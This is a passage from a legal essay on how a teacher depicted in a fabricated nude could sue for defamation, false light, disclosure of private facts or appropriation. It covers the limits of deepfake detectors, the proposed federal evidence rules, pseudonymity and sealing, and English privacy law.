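Her sworn denial is the only evidence on the list that she always has. She is unusually unlikely to be mistaken, though people tend to discount her denial because she has an obvious motive to lie. Someone who testifies that a video shows a real meeting may have been fooled by a good fake, but a woman knows whether she undressed for a photographer in her own classroom. The one gap in her denial is that she could have been filmed secretly, so her lawyer should have her say that she has never been undressed in that room, as well as that she never posed. The statement should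 stop there because, as Pearl Jones's case made plain, a witness who denies more than the picture shows invites questions about the rest of her life.

### When nobody knows who posted it

If the poster is anonymous and the image has no source, the teacher has only her denial, an expert and perhaps a watermark. That is weak evidence for a trial, but she first has to identify somebody to sue, which means persuading a judge to order the website or internet provider to reveal who the poster is.

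American courts often require some proof before they unmask an anonymous speaker. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court required a defamation plaintiff to offer enough evidence to survive summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) on every element within the plaintiff's control. The teacher knows whether she posed, so her affidavit should satisfy this test on falsity. Once the poster is identified, she can seek the records and admissions that anonymity had put out of reach.

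The case is harder when the reposter is known but the maker is not, because the reposter has no records to hand over. The teacher can answer a convincing image with her denial and an expert. Her lawyer can also make the reposter admit under oath that he has no original file and can't give a date or name a photographer. She should win if he has to prove the image is real, but if she has to prove it is fake, the case may depend on how far jurors trust her expert.

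### How far to trust a detector

A detector is a program that estimates the likelihood that software made an image. It is usually trained on labelled real and fake pictures. It learns the traces left by the generators in its training set, and newer generators leave different traces.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024*, which Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues published in 2025, tested leading open-source detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024, including material from social media and from users of a detection service. On images, the detectors' average score was 45 percent lower than on older tests. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine picture. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a 45 percent drop would take a detector from 0.95 to about 0.52. Commercial detectors did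 better than the open-source ones, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

Those fakes are two years old, and generators have improved a great deal since. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a panel in Boston on October 15, 2026, before the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence. Shira Anderson of OpenAI told the committee that she does not believe there will be a scientific method for detecting AI images, and Devin Norder of Meta said people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material. Both work on provenance labels, which become more valuable if detection fails, and Brinsa treats their view as an honest but unproven prediction. Still, their companies build the generators, so a plaintiff would be unwise to rest her case on their being wrong.

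Even a fairly good detector can mislead a jury. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a detector flags 80 of every 100 fakes and wrongly flags 10 of every 100 genuine photographs. A juror who first thought the nude image was equally likely to be real or fake should be about 89 percent sure it is fake after hearing that the detector flagged it.

Another juror trusts photographs and initially thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that this one is fake. Out of 1,000 pictures with the same odds, about 100 would be fake, and the detector would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 90 of the 900 genuine pictures. More than half of the flagged pictures would be real, so after hearing the expert he should still think it slightly more likely than not that the teacher posed. She would then fail to persuade him if she had to prove that the picture was fake.

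A clean result would badly hurt the plaintiff's case. The detector misses 20 of every 100 fakes and clears 90 of every 100 genuine photographs, so a juror who thought the image was 50 percent likely to be fake should lower that to about 18 percent after a clean result. If the image came from a newer generator whose fakes the detector rarely catches, a clean result should barely change his estimate. But he would have to know that, and a jury is likely to take "no sign of AI" as confirmation that the picture is genuine.

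Using more detectors also raises the chance of a false alarm. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 10 percent of genuine photographs and their errors are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will flag any given real picture. A competent defence lawyer will ask how many programs the expert tried, what the others reported, and whether anyone measured the error rate on pictures like this one, which a phone app produced and a chat service compressed. The percentage a program displays beside its result is usually its own score, not the chance that the picture is fake.

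The expert is more useful for overlaying the nude image on the staff photograph, because jurors can check the match themselves and the comparison does not depend on which generator the parent used.

### How a contested picture gets into evidence

Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires whoever offers an item to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what that person says it is. The judge does not decide whether the item is authentic. Testimony from a witness with knowledge is usually enough.

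The teacher offers the file only as the picture the parent posted, so she does not have to vouch for it as a photograph. Another member of the group can confirm that he posted it by testifying that it came from his account. If he offers it as a true photograph of her, he needs his own evidence that it is one, and lying about that under oath would be perjury.

Since 2023, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has considered whether Rule 901 is too lenient now that anyone can make a convincing fake. In its May 2026 report, the committee decided against an amendment for now because courts had seen few examples (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). A survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, supported this decision. Brinsa reports that 931 federal judges responded, a rate of 45 percent, and that 15 of them said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video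 or recording as a deepfake.

The survey probably provides little evidence about intimate images. It covered federal courts, but a defamation suit between two people from the same state normally goes to a state court. Brinsa notes that a Virginia state judge called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images. The survey also covered only challenges, so it missed any fake that nobody questioned.

The committee has kept a draft, proposed Rule 901(c), in case it changes its mind. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication. The other side could then use the item only by persuading the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the present one. According to Brinsa, the latest version, dated September 15, would not apply to a party who offers a deepfake to prove that it is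 fake, so it would not obstruct the teacher's own use of the picture.

It might help her keep the parent from presenting the picture as real, if her denial counts as sufficient evidence. The draft note excludes a "broad claim of 'deepfake'", which seems to mean an unsupported accusation. Sworn testimony from the person shown is evidence, and a reasonable juror could believe it. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, has also proposed a list of facts that could support the claim, including odd metadata, a missing original file, the other side's known use of generative tools, and independent evidence that contradicts the item. None of the listed facts concerns the plaintiff's body, and Brinsa, who counts eight, observes that at most two concern what anyone can see or hear in the item itself.

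A related proposal could limit her own evidence. Draft Rule 707 would apply when a party offers an AI system's output, such as a detector's report, without an expert witness. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably reached its result, and the draft note suggests that a judge should usually exclude output from a process nobody can explain, unless studies show a low error rate. At present she could try to introduce a printout under Rule 901(b)(9), which covers a process shown to produce an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines a proposal by the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried to abolish that provision. The stricter rule would make her pay for an expert, but it would also stop the parent from showing the jury a free website's "likely authentic" result without one.

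Neither draft is close to becoming law. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. That autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

Canada is also relying mostly on existing rules. In October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council, a body of senior judges, published guidance that Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, describes as a non-binding explanation of existing law. Under the guidance, a judge should neither accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it without considering it. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), which the guidance cites, an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated.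 Ontario is going a little further. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that a committee was drafting civil rules that cover deepfakes, with the text due in November.

### Is ordinary cross-examination enough?

In *Deepest Fakes*, a George Washington Law Review article, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) argue that courts can cope with fakes without much new law. Proposals that rely on experts to spot fakes assume that a fake will always have some flaw. The article asks what happens when a fake has none, and calls such fakes "deepest fakes".

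They answer that courts have always handled evidence that anyone can falsify. Witnesses lie, and people have staged and retouched photographs since photography began. Courts let each side question the other's evidence and show the jury the circumstances, such as who made it, when, and why anybody should believe them, rather than relying on a machine to detect lies. On this view, a perfect fake puts video on the same footing as testimony, and jurors will learn not to trust a recording on sight.

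This works well for the teacher when the parent has to authenticate the picture, because even a convincing image does not give the parent a photographer or an original file.

The argument is weaker on privacy, which is not its subject. The more the outcome depends on context, the more information about the plaintiff's private life the defendant will request. Adversarial testing could correctly determine whether the image is fake and still expose her in the way she feared.

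The method also needs an opponent with the means to fight. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that was convincing enough to produce an indictment. The government later dropped the charges without explanation on the docket, and the fabrication came out in open court only when the informant was sentenced. Nobody has established that AI was involved, and the case never reached trial, the stage on which Diamantis and colleagues rely. The defendant was still indicted, and a plaintiff without money for a long lawsuit would also be harmed well before cross-examination began.

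### Keeping her name out of the file

A plaintiff who never discusses her body can still lose her privacy if the case title names her. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 10 requires a complaint to name the parties, and The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes suing under a pseudonym as a rare exception.

In the most relevant ruling, on July 30, 2026, Judge P. Casey Pitts of the federal court for northern California let all four plaintiffs in *Doe v. X.AI Corp.* keep their pseudonyms. The plaintiffs say Grok made sexual images of them. *Nudified deepfake victims in suit against xAI can remain anonymous*, from internetcases, describes them as four women, but KQED identifies one, New Jersey Doe, as a man.

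That court's test appears in *Doe v. Tea Dating Advice, Inc* (2025), which follows the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Advanced Textile* (2000). A plaintiff who wants to use a pseudonym must show that her need for anonymity outweighs the prejudice to the other side and the public's interest in knowing who she is. When she fears retaliation, the judge considers how severe the threatened harm is, whether her fear is reasonable and how vulnerable she is.

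xAI argued that the case involved no compelling privacy interest, that pseudonyms would complicate its witness interviews and raise its costs, and that the public had an interest in knowing who was suing. It also filed a separate motion against one plaintiff, known as South Carolina Roe. Unlike the others, she is not alleged to use X. KQED reports her allegation that her father used Grok to alter images of her as a minor, and she learned in February that he had been arrested on charges involving child sexual abuse material. In a June brief about a plaintiff's pseudonym, Mealey's' *Entities Behind Grok AI Contest Need For Pseudonymity In Deepfake Suit* (2026) reports, the companies said that using her real name did not implicate privacy concerns.

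Pitts rejected all of this. He found that the plaintiffs risked severe harm, including emotional distress and damage to their reputations and employment. He considered their fears reasonable because critics of Grok's deepfakes had commonly faced harassment campaigns, and considered them especially vulnerable because Grok could produce more images of them once people knew their names. In his view, xAI had not shown much prejudice, since it could still learn who they were in discovery and only the public filings would hide their names. He also reasoned that disclosing their names could lead strangers to find and view the images they were suing over.

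The separate reason would help the teacher most, because anyone who learned her name from the docket could look for the nude. Her fear of retaliation would carry less weight, since the parent has no large group of online supporters. Her difficulty is that she is suing an individual. Volokh (2026) uses the term "one-sided pseudonymity" for suits in which the plaintiff is hidden while the defendant is named, as in some sexual assault suits. A company loses little from this arrangement, but a named parent may lose his job over an accusation that nobody has yet proved. A judge could hide both names, which would also protect the teacher better, because naming the parent and the school would tell most of the town who she is.

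Other courts may be stricter. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), which covers Texas, denied motions for pseudonyms in another case and left the question to the trial judge. It stressed that disclosure is generally favoured and that judges must do their own balancing. xAI tried to move the Grok case to Texas, where a new judge might have been asked to reconsider the use of pseudonyms. The California court refused to transfer or pause the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

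A plaintiff may also lose the use of a pseudonym before the case ends. Pitts observed that he could require the plaintiffs to use their full names at trial. In a case over material that somebody allegedly produced about a woman with ChatGPT and sent to her family and colleagues, her lawyers told The Volokh Conspiracy that they would not seek to keep the pseudonyms for the whole case. A plaintiff who cannot bear to be named has to think about settling before trial, and a defendant who knows this can offer less.

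Pseudonyms pose a further problem for defamation plaintiffs, because many of them sue to clear their names. The public can't connect a judgment for Jane Doe to the teacher who won it. She could show a copy privately to a school that asked, which may be all she wants. Someone whose fakes already circulate under her full name might prefer a public verdict.

### Keeping the picture out of the file

The teacher also has to prove what the image contains. Federal Rule of Evidence 1002 generally requires the original, or a reliable copy, to prove the content of a photograph, and the committee that wrote it gave defamation by photograph as an example of when it applies. But Rule 1007 lets a party prove the content through the other side's testimony or written statement. If the parent admits in a deposition what the picture shows, the jury may never need to see it. The two sides can also agree on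 a written description.

When somebody does have to look, a judge has several ways to limit the audience:

- A protective order under Rule 26, for good cause, can restrict who may hold copies during discovery and forbid the parent to share them or to identify her.
- The court can seal the exhibit, so that it stays out of the public file, and require a blurred or cropped version in public filings.
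- The judge can view the picture alone, in what lawyers call an *in camera* review, to decide a preliminary dispute such as whether it is admissible.
- At trial, jurors can see it on their own screens while the public gallery does not.

If the parties dispute whether the picture is authentic, the judge normally cannot be the only person to view it at trial, because either side may demand a jury. The parties can agree to waive a jury, but a defendant who thinks the picture will embarrass the plaintiff has a strong reason to refuse.

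Sealing also needs a justification, since the public has a general right to inspect court records. The Supreme Court accepted in *Nixon v. Warner Communications* (1978) that a court may keep its files from being used "to gratify private spite or promote public scandal", and a fabricated nude is a clear example of material that could be used that way. Keeping the public from hearing what is said in court is a harder request. The plaintiffs in the Grok case asked Pitts to close the courtroom for any argument that would reveal an identity or discuss sealed exhibits, because a lawyer who describes a sealed picture aloud partly undoes the seal.

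The 2022 federal statute that lets people sue over intimate images disclosed without consent, 15 U.S.C. 6851, allows but does not require a court to grant an injunction maintaining the confidentiality of a plaintiff who uses a pseudonym. The provision does not cover exhibits or discovery.

The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill that the Senate passed on January 13, 2026, would amend that statute to cover fabricated images expressly and would add a fuller privacy paragraph. The court could permit a pseudonym, require the parties to redact identifying information or file documents under seal, and issue a protective order for discovery. The order could provide that the image "shall remain in the care, custody, and control of the court". Similar wording already applies in federal criminal cases to child sexual abuse material, which the defence must normally inspect without receiving a copy. Under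 such an order, the parent's lawyers in the teacher's case could study the nude at the courthouse but could not take a copy away.

The bill uses "may" throughout, so a judge could still refuse. California's statute on distributing private intimate images gives more certainty because it lets a plaintiff sue as Doe without first winning a balancing test. English law goes further. Once a person alleges one of a list of sexual offences, it is generally a crime to publish anything likely to identify her during her lifetime. The list includes sharing a genuine or fabricated intimate image without consent.

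The bill's protections would cover any civil action filed under the statute, so a plaintiff who added a defamation claim to the same lawsuit should be protected on both claims. If she sued only for defamation, she would have to rely on the general rules and on whichever judge was assigned her case.

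## False light and disclosure of private facts

The teacher's lawyer will probably want to add privacy claims to her defamation suit. Two of the older ones, false light and disclosure of private facts, depend on whether the nude is real. She can win on false light only if the picture conveys something untrue about her, and on disclosure only if it reveals something true.

### False light

SeltzerWiki's *False Light and Publicity* reproduces the *Restatement* definition, which requires publicity, a false impression that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and a defendant who knew the impression was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This last requirement, the actual malice standard, applies in false light even when the plaintiff is a private figure. The teacher can meet it against the parent who ran the app, but probably not against a neighbour who forwarded the nude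 thinking it was real. In a defamation suit, the neighbour's carelessness would usually be enough.

A false light plaintiff does not have to prove any loss of reputation. The Minnesota Supreme Court explained in *Lake v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (1998) that defamation concerns a person's standing in the outside world, while false light protects "one's inner self". If the defendant argues that nobody ought to think less of a woman who poses nude, the plaintiff can agree and still say that a reasonable person would be appalled to find such a picture of herself in circulation.

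She still has to prove falsity, and the burden may be heavier than in defamation. The presumption of falsity developed in the law of libel and slander. False light is much newer. Osorio (2010), in *Twilight*, traces the name to a 1960 article by the law professor William Prosser. The plaintiff must prove the false impression as part of the claim. In Iowa, the parent might therefore have to prove the nude real to defeat the plaintiff's libel claim, while the plaintiff had to prove it fake to the same jury to win on false light.

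The two leading Supreme Court cases both involved ordinary families in the news. In 1952, escaped convicts held James Hill's family hostage in their home and left them unharmed. A later novel and play, *The Desperate Hours*, told of a family whose captors beat the father and son and sexually insulted the daughter. Hill sued over a *Life* magazine article that he said gave the impression that the play showed what had happened to his family. In *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967), the Court held that he could not recover for a false report on a newsworthy matter without proving that the publisher knew the report was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

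Margaret Cantrell met that standard. Her husband died when a bridge over the Ohio River collapsed in 1967, and a reporter for the Cleveland *Plain Dealer* later wrote about the family. According to *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing Co*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, the article falsely implied that she had been present at an interview with her children. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the newspaper in 1974, with one justice dissenting. Because the evidence showed knowing or reckless falsehood, the Court did not decide whether a state could let a private plaintiff win by proving less.

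The highest courts of North Carolina (1984), Massachusetts (1989), Texas (1994), Minnesota (1998), Colorado (2002) and Florida (2008) have declined to recognise false light. Julian Byrd, who sued *Hustler* in Florida for false light and libel, could bring only the libel claim there today. Courts in New York and Virginia also reject the tort, and according to National Academies Press neither state has a common-law right to privacy. Older lists include Missouri, but *Missouri Court of Appeals Recognizes False Light Invasion of Privacy*, a note by the law firm Brooks Pierce, reports that an appeals court there later accepted the claim, although the state's supreme court had not yet ruled. *Lake* also listed North Dakota and Wyoming as states that had recognised none of the four privacy torts by 1998, so a plaintiff in either would need to check for later rulings.

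Courts that reject false light usually say it duplicates defamation without the safeguards for speech that limit defamation suits. Osorio adds that plaintiffs use it to pad their complaints and intimidate defendants. The duplication argument is fairly convincing for a realistic nude that isn't labelled as fake, because such an image is normally defamatory. A teacher in Texas would lose little by being unable to sue for false light, unless her judge decided the picture could not damage her reputation.

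### Disclosure of private facts

Publicising a genuine nude is a textbook case of disclosure of private facts, because it is highly offensive and the public has no legitimate concern with the image. The *Restatement*'s section on the tort, *Publicity Given to Private Life* (1977), covers "true statements of fact", so truth is not a defence.

The photograph in *Lake* was real. Elli Lake, 19, and Melissa Weber, 20, were on holiday in Mexico in 1995 when Weber's sister photographed them naked in the shower. They took the film to a Wal-Mart photo lab in Minnesota, which returned their pictures with a notice that it had not printed one or more of them because of their "nature". An acquaintance later hinted at knowing about the photograph, a friend said a Wal-Mart employee had shown her a copy, and by February 1996 Lake had heard that copies were circulating in the community. The women sued for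 all four privacy torts. The court adopted disclosure, appropriation and intrusion (prying into someone's private affairs) and let those claims go ahead, but refused to adopt false light.

Suppose the employee had instead run one of their clothed holiday pictures through a nudify app. The women could not have sued for false light in Minnesota, and Wal-Mart would have argued against the disclosure claim that the picture revealed nothing. Peng and Lee (2025), in *Reimagining U.S. Tort Law for Deepfake Harms*, accept that argument as a description of current American law. They think the disclosure tort generally does not fit deepfakes, because their makers use fiction or pictures that were already public.

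### Three colleagues or thousands of strangers

Both privacy claims require publicity, which means wider disclosure than the "publication" that defamation requires. Suppose the parent emails the nude to three of the teacher's colleagues. One reader would be enough for defamation, but under the *Restatement*, telling a private fact to "a single person or even to a small group" is not publicity. In its example, a creditor does not invade a debtor's privacy by writing to the debtor's employer, but does by posting the debt in his shop window.

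The teacher would therefore probably lose on both privacy claims, whether the nude was real or fake. Publicity includes telling so many people that the matter is substantially certain to become public knowledge, and she could argue that a nude of a teacher is bound to spread. But three people is a small audience to support that argument. She would have a better chance in a state that relaxes the publicity rule when the audience matters especially to the plaintiff. In *Miller v. Motorola* (1990), an Illinois appeals court let an employee sue after her employer allegedly told her coworkers about her mastectomy.

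If the parent posts the nude on an open website and 4,000 people view it, that is plainly publicity, because the *Restatement* treats letters to a thousand men about an actress's private life as enough. The school parents' group falls in between, but its 200 members make it more like a magazine of small circulation, which counts as publicity, than like three colleagues.

| Claim | The picture must be | Emailed to three colleagues | Posted to thousands |
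|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | False, though in some states the defendant must prove it true | Possible | Possible |
| False light | False | Probably fails for lack of publicity | Possible, if the state recognises the tort |
| Disclosure of private facts | True | Probably fails for lack of publicity | Possible, on the usual view only if the picture is genuine |

### Having to say whether it is real

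The nude had 4,000 viewers, which is enough publicity for either privacy claim, but the teacher has to choose between them. She gives up disclosure if she says that the image is fake, and false light and defamation if she says that it is real. Because it is fake, she can truthfully say so and keep the latter two claims, but this also tells anyone who reads the complaint something about her body.

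Other women's choices add to this pressure. A woman whose genuine picture has leaked cannot honestly allege that it is false, so she will sue for disclosure alone. Readers will learn to treat a complaint that alleges only disclosure as an admission that the picture is genuine, and this inference will grow stronger as more women with fabricated pictures deny them. If a woman with a fabricated picture left out the claims that depend on falsity to avoid discussing her body, people would assume the body shown is hers.

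Some pictures are partly real. Suppose a former partner has a genuine nude of the teacher and uses software to add a sexual act. She can sue for disclosure because the body is hers and for false light because the act never happened, but to explain the two claims she has to say which part is real. A nudify app's picture can also happen to be accurate, showing strangers roughly what she looks like undressed although she never posed for it.

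### Pleading both

In the United States, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 8(d) appears to offer a way out by letting a party plead inconsistent claims in the alternative. The teacher might allege that the nude is fabricated and puts her in a false light or, if the jury finds it is genuine, that the parent disclosed a private matter.

Alternative pleading is meant for people who do not know which version is true. In the Illinois case *McCormick v. Kopmann* (1959), a widow alleged that her husband had been driving carefully and, alternatively, that tavern keepers she was also suing had made him drunk. The court allowed this because she had not been in the car, but it said that a party may not plead inconsistent facts when she must know which is true. A woman normally knows whether she posed for a picture, but alternative pleading could still help someone who was filmed while unconscious, or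 who sent a partner many pictures years ago and cannot tell whether this is one of them.

The teacher can avoid that problem by keeping her facts consistent and varying only the legal theory. She would allege that she never posed, that software produced the picture, and that the parent is still liable for exposing a private matter. Her lawyer would have to persuade the judge that a fabricated nude can be a disclosure, but she would not have contradicted herself. *Pornographic Deep Fakes* (Keren-Paz, 2025) notes that the plaintiff in *Doe v. K.G.*, a New Jersey suit filed in 2024, did something similar. She was 14, and a classmate had made and shared the image. Her common-law claims were for disclosure and intrusion, not defamation or false light.

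Pleading both claims also weakens a plea of truth. If the parent answers the defamation claim by swearing that the nude is genuine, he admits that he showed a private picture of her to 4,000 people, which is most of what she must prove for disclosure. He avoids this where she has the burden of proving falsity, because he does not have to plead truth.

Alternative pleading mainly delays the point at which she must say whether the body is hers. It can keep the answer out of the public complaint, and a judge is likely to let both theories proceed until the facts come out. The parent can then ask her in a deposition, and a protective order can keep her answer from the public but not from him.

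Even if she brings both claims, she could lose both before jurors who are sure that one of them is justified. This could happen if the jurors are certain that the defendant spread the picture but think it equally likely to be real or fake. He has wronged her either way, but she has not shown that the picture is more likely fake than real, as false light requires, or more likely real than fake, as disclosure requires. A judge might let the jurors combine the two claims, but she could not count on it.

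### Keren-Paz's argument that truth should not matter

Tsachi Keren-Paz, a professor of private law at the University of Sheffield, argues that anyone who distributes a realistic intimate fake of an identifiable person should be liable for breach of privacy, whether or not the picture is accurate. The claim would depend on the kind of thing the picture shows, so the person shown could deny its accuracy but would not have to.

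He argues that if the size of a man's penis is private, then statements that it is 8, 12 or 20 centimetres long all invade the man's privacy, although at most one can be true. He compares private subjects to genes and the possible facts about them to alleles, the different versions of a gene. If the gene is private, so is every allele. On this view, a woman's naked body is a private subject, so a fabricated picture of it breaches her privacy even if it looks nothing like her.

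Keren-Paz also argues that if people have to sue in defamation over false private facts and in privacy over true ones, the court must find out whether the facts are true, and so must investigate the subject that the plaintiff wanted left alone. He doubts that anonymity solves this, because some courts refuse it, it can fail, and the plaintiff still has to discuss the matter in front of her opponent, the lawyers and sometimes people close to her. His example is a gay teenager from a religious family whom someone threatens to expose. Hiding the teenager's name from the public does not help if the parents learn the truth from the litigation.

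He adds that the humiliation is the same whether the image is real or fake. The American scholar Melville Nimmer made that point in 1968 about a photograph that put a woman's face on someone else's nude body, and Kugler and Pace's surveys support it. Keren-Paz would let a plaintiff sue for both defamation and invasion of privacy, as long as she did not recover twice for the same harm.

The practical argument is stronger because it does not depend on accepting the gene comparison. Critics can fairly object that the comparison would turn every false rumour about somebody's health or marriage into a breach of privacy, and that people could use it to avoid the truth defence in cases that are really about reputation. In a 2023 essay for the Canadian Bar Association, Szemok-Uto raised a different objection, that someone who posts photographs of her face publicly has no privacy left in them. But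 the teacher's staff photograph made only her face public, not her naked body. Szemok-Uto also doubted that a deepfake contains any claim that someone could disprove, but a realistic nude does convey that the woman shown posed for it.

American courts would have to address the First Amendment as well as redefine a word. The *Restatement* warns that the First Amendment may not allow liability even for disclosing true private facts. *Hill* requires knowing or reckless falsehood when the subject is newsworthy. A claim that ignored truth altogether could make a publisher liable for honest, careful reporting of a scandal. That danger is small when the picture shows a private person, since even a genuine nude of the teacher would be of no legitimate concern to the public.

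### English law on false private information

English judges have already accepted much of Keren-Paz's position for written statements. In the tort of misuse of private information, the claimant must first show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The judge then weighs her right to private life against the defendant's freedom of expression. In *McKennitt v. Ash* (2006), the singer Loreena McKennitt sued over a book by a former friend, who argued that privacy law did not protect her against untrue statements. Lord Justice Longmore called truth or falsity "an irrelevant inquiry" in deciding whether information is private.

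Two later cases recognised the problem of self-exposure directly. In *Cooper v. Turrell* (2011), the defendant disclosed a chief executive's health problems and wrongly said that he had a brain tumour. To correct this, the executive had to tell his board and clients what was wrong with him, and the judge took his distress at doing so into account. In *XJA v. News Group Newspapers* (2010), the judge kept a celebrity anonymous after he argued that he would face speculation if he stayed silent about a false story and intrusive attention if he denied it.

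No English court has yet ruled on a deepfake. Moosavian (2026), in *Saving ‘Souls’?*, argues that extending the tort to them is logically necessary. In *P v. Quigley* (2008), a judge stopped the online publication of a novella that put a thinly disguised couple into invented sexual scenes. English judges also regard photographs as more intrusive than words, so Moosavian thinks it would make little sense to protect the couple from a story but not from a video of the same scenes. The closest case on images is *GYH v. Persons Unknown* (2017), in which a sex worker complained of false allegations and altered intimate pictures, but the judge did not analyse the pictures separately.

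Some of the tests are poorly suited to fabricated images. To decide whether a claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy, judges consider what she was doing and where, but the scene in the teacher's image never took place. They also ask how the publisher got the information, and the parent took the staff photograph from a public source. Moosavian answers the second point by citing the case of the model Naomi Campbell, which shows that an ordinary picture can become part of an invasion of privacy. She won over a photograph taken in a public street because the newspaper used it to illustrate a story about her treatment for drug addiction.

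Some, including the scholars John Hartshorne and Nicole Moreham, doubt that *McKennitt* settles the matter, partly because the book mixed true and false statements. English judges can also block a privacy claim as an abuse of process if it is really about reputation. A claimant left with only defamation normally has one year to sue, rather than the six allowed for misuse of private information. A judge will rarely grant an early injunction in a defamation case if the defendant says he will prove the statement true, so a maker willing to lie could keep a fabricated nude online until trial.

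Truth can also matter at the second stage. In *Mullen v. Lyles* (2025), Mr Justice Fordham held that the truth of information is normally irrelevant to whether it is private, but that a judge may have to consider it when a defendant argues that publication was in the public interest. This would rarely affect the teacher, but a minister shown in a fabricated video with a lobbyist might still have to prove that the meeting never took place, because a real meeting would be newsworthy. Keren-Paz accepts that such disputes can intrude on the claimant's privacy, but thinks that deciding truth in every case would intrude more.

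### Parody and admitted fakes

A caption that admits the picture is fake usually defeats a defamation claim, and probably a false light claim too. Keren-Paz would still allow a privacy claim, though he presents this part of his argument as provisional.

Keren-Paz applies his argument to a hard case, a 2015 leaflet for an evening of fringe bands in Israel. It showed Ayelet Shaked, a right-wing member of parliament, half undressed and wearing an armband that resembled a swastika. She never sued. Keren-Paz regards the armband as a fair, if vile, attack on her politics. He objects to the nudity, which was unrelated to anything she had said and which he considers a way of silencing women in particular. He cites psychological experiments in which even a denial such as "Jeanie did not slap her little brother" damaged the subject's reputation, and a 2025 study in which satire led people to judge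 its target more harshly than direct criticism did. None of this research tested sexual images, so it offers only indirect support.

His legal approach treats an admitted fake as an opinion based on private facts, namely the woman's naked body. He recognizes that this could become censorship and would have the judge address that risk when weighing privacy against expression. He would consider a crude nude caricature of a politician fair if it responded to the politician's own sexual conduct, and he gives Donald Trump as an example.

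The main obstacle in Europe is *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007). An artist had painted public figures, including a politician, in sexual acts, using photographs for their faces. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Austria had violated freedom of expression by banning the painting from exhibition, because nobody could take it as a description of the politician's private life. Moosavian would give clearly fictional satire similar protection, but would give much less to sexual deepfakes, which she thinks harm women as a group. An English judge would have to decide whether writing "parody" under a photorealistic nude makes it more like the painting or leaves it a sexual deepfake.

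## Appropriation and emotional distress, which need no proof of falsity

Judges would have to change the law before a plaintiff could bring the privacy claim Keren-Paz proposes. American courts already recognise two torts, appropriation and intentional infliction of emotional distress, in which it doesn't matter whether a picture is real, at least between private people. But both have requirements that many people shown in fabricated images will struggle to meet.

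### Using someone's face without permission

Under the *Restatement*, a person who takes someone's name or likeness for "his own use or benefit" is liable for appropriation. In *Reframing Deepfakes* (2026), Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, writes that a plaintiff under California's common law must prove that the defendant used her identity for his own advantage, "commercially or otherwise", without her consent, and that the use injured her. Rothman reports that almost every state has a claim of this kind and that none has rejected it for living people.

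The right of publicity is a person's right to control the use of her identity, especially for commercial purposes. Many courts treat it as another name for appropriation. Missouri separates the two, requiring a commercial advantage for the right of publicity and any advantage for appropriation.

To plead appropriation, the teacher would allege that the parent used her face, that he gained something by it, that she never agreed, and that it hurt her. She could allege the same things if he had stolen a genuine nude from her phone, so nobody reading the complaint could tell whether the body is hers. She therefore avoids having to choose between false light and disclosure. The parent would also have no good reason to demand photographs of her body, because each side can obtain only information relevant to a claim or defence, and her anatomy is relevant to none of the four elements.

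Admitting that the picture is fake does not help the defendant either. Rothman observes that an unauthorised deepfake can humiliate someone even when nobody believes it is real. A caption saying the picture is fake would probably defeat a defamation claim, but it does not defeat this one.

Her body could matter if the picture did not show her face. In *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts* (1984), New York's highest court let a woman and her small daughter sue over an advertisement for a cellulite product that showed them nude from behind. Her husband had recognised them, and the court thought a jury could identify them by features such as their hair, build and posture. Such a plaintiff has to argue that the body is hers. This should be rare with a synthetic intimate image, since the face is usually what makes it a picture of her.

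Her past could also come up when the jury decides damages. If she asks for compensation for humiliation, the parent may argue that she had shared nude pictures before and suffered less than she claims. In states whose statutes provide a fixed sum, she can reduce that risk by asking only for that sum.

### Four people who might post the picture

Some states, including New York, limit the claim to commercial uses. In 1902, New York's highest court held that a young woman could not sue a company that had used her portrait without permission on more than 25,000 posters advertising flour. After a public outcry, the legislature passed a law in 1903 that lets people sue over the use of their name or picture without written consent, but only if the use was for advertising or trade. Judge Cardamone recounted this history in the Second Circuit's *Lerman v. Flynt Distributing Co.* (1984).

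A California statute of 1971 similarly covers uses in products and advertising. It now guarantees a successful plaintiff at least $750. Rothman says the legislature wanted to make such suits worthwhile for people who are not celebrities. But under the statute the loser pays the winner's legal fees, so a teacher who sued and lost might have to pay for the parent's lawyer.

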